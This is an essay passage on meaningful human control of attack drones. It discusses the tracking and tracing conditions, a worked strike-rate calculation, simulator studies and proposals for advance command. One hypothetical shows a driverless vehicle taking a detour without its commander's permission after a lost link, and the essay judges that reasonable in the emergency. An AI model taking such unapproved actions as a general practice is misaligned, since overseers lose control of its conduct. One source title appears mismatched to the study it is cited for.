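The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which it can and should work, and it should stay within them. For a click-to-confirm drone, these could be limited to roads without medical traffic, and to distances and light in which crews can tell an ambulance from an army truck. The software could enforce part of this by disabling the confirm button beyond a certain range. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral boundaries to stay blurred, so people still have to judge when to depart from them.

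People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The operator has to know that a box indicates only resemblance, and the software has to keep track of which of two neighbouring trucks he meant and which trucks he has already rejected.

The third property is that a person's ability to control the system should be at least as great as his authority over it, and his authority at least as great as his responsibility. An operator with a reject key has the authority to spare the wounded, but if the red cross is smaller than a pixel, he lacks the ability, and the army shouldn't hold him responsible for missing it. The army could improve the camera, let him fly closer before deciding, or take away his authority to attack from that distance.

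Finally, there should be explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. The links should run forward, so that a person is aware of his responsibility when he decides, and backward, so that investigators can later identify the decisions that led to an outcome. Besides the operator's click, the log would have to record the video he saw, the version of the detector, the threshold, and who chose the classes and the setting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this requirement for explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition.

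### Attempts to measure the conditions

How much tracking and tracing is enough remains open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave others to decide how reliably a weapon must respond to the facts. An army could therefore claim that its drones are under meaningful human control, and outsiders would have no agreed way to check.

Most attempts to measure the conditions concern cars. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes an earlier model of his that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. Averaging such scores for drones could mislead. An engineer with high technical but low moral understanding and a commander with the opposite scores would look good on average, even though neither meets the tracing condition.

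*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users in 2025. Their method locates failures, such as gaps between what drivers expect and what the car does, but doesn't produce a pass mark. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers a compliance metric based on the account, but for cyber operations.

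*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a confirming click. In a simulator, 24 drivers used a car that partly steered itself. In each automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. Afterwards, drivers rated how much control and responsibility they had felt, and how well they and the car had understood each other.

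George and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that drivers who reacted more slowly reported feeling more in control. The drivers were all young people from one university, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on drone operators' reports that they feel in control.

Trainers could measure tracking more directly by adapting the simulator test that uses wrong boxes, so that crews see the same scenes with and without wounded people in the truck. Suppose a careful crew attacks 90 per cent of lawful trucks and 10 per cent of trucks in which it can see wounded people. Of 100 trucks carrying wounded people, 60 show a visible sign before the click, 30 have a sign too small to see, and 10 show a sign only after the click. The crew would attack 6 of the first group, 27 of the second and 9 of the third. Its attack rate would therefore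 be 42 per cent, which is 48 percentage points lower than for lawful trucks. A crew that accepts every box would show no difference.

Perfect attention would reduce the 42 only to 36, because the crew can't respond to signs it doesn't see in time. A better camera that made 20 of the 30 small signs visible would reduce it to 26 with the same crew. An army that tested only its operators would miss this larger improvement. The test wouldn't settle how many such strikes are acceptable, which is a moral question.

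### Whether responsible command in advance is enough

Some authors think people can do the important work before the flight. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* summarises her, holds that control is spread over the whole targeting process rather than concentrated in the decision to fire. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control without an operator at the moment of attack.

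Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before a mission, the people in charge would work through a weapon's likely decisions in a simulation slowed down or sped up to a pace at which humans can think. They would then authorise certain actions in an explicit contract.

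In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose instead to build on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. They think meaningful human control limits the benefits of autonomy. But they define such control as supervision by an operator who can directly oversee the system and intervene, which is narrower than the account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who accept control from a distance.

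The disagreement is about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues say there is always a chain of responsibility, because people always make the decisions that lead to a weapon's deployment, and they would ensure accountability at the level of the military unit. The engineer and the commander in the truck case belong to such a chain, yet neither understood enough to meet the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same objection to Roorda, arguing that following a procedure doesn't guarantee that a commander understands the weapon. Devitt's proposal comes closer to meeting the condition, because she would require decision-makers to learn about the weapon through trials, exercises and simulation.

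Even a commander who understands the weapon can't ensure tracking by giving good orders. He can order crews to spare trucks that carry wounded people, but the order has no effect if neither the crew nor the software can recognise such a truck. Orders given in advance work best when they account for this limit, for example by forbidding attacks beyond the range at which a red cross is visible.

Orders also have to cover a lost link. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier. Its commander wants to be consulted about any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour without permission. This is sensible when waiting could kill the soldier. An attack drone that loses its link before the click usually has the safer option of not attacking,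 and its commander can order that in advance. In case the link fails after the click, the commander can also order the drone beforehand to break off if it detects a red cross, but this will save the people in the truck only if the software recognises the cross in time.
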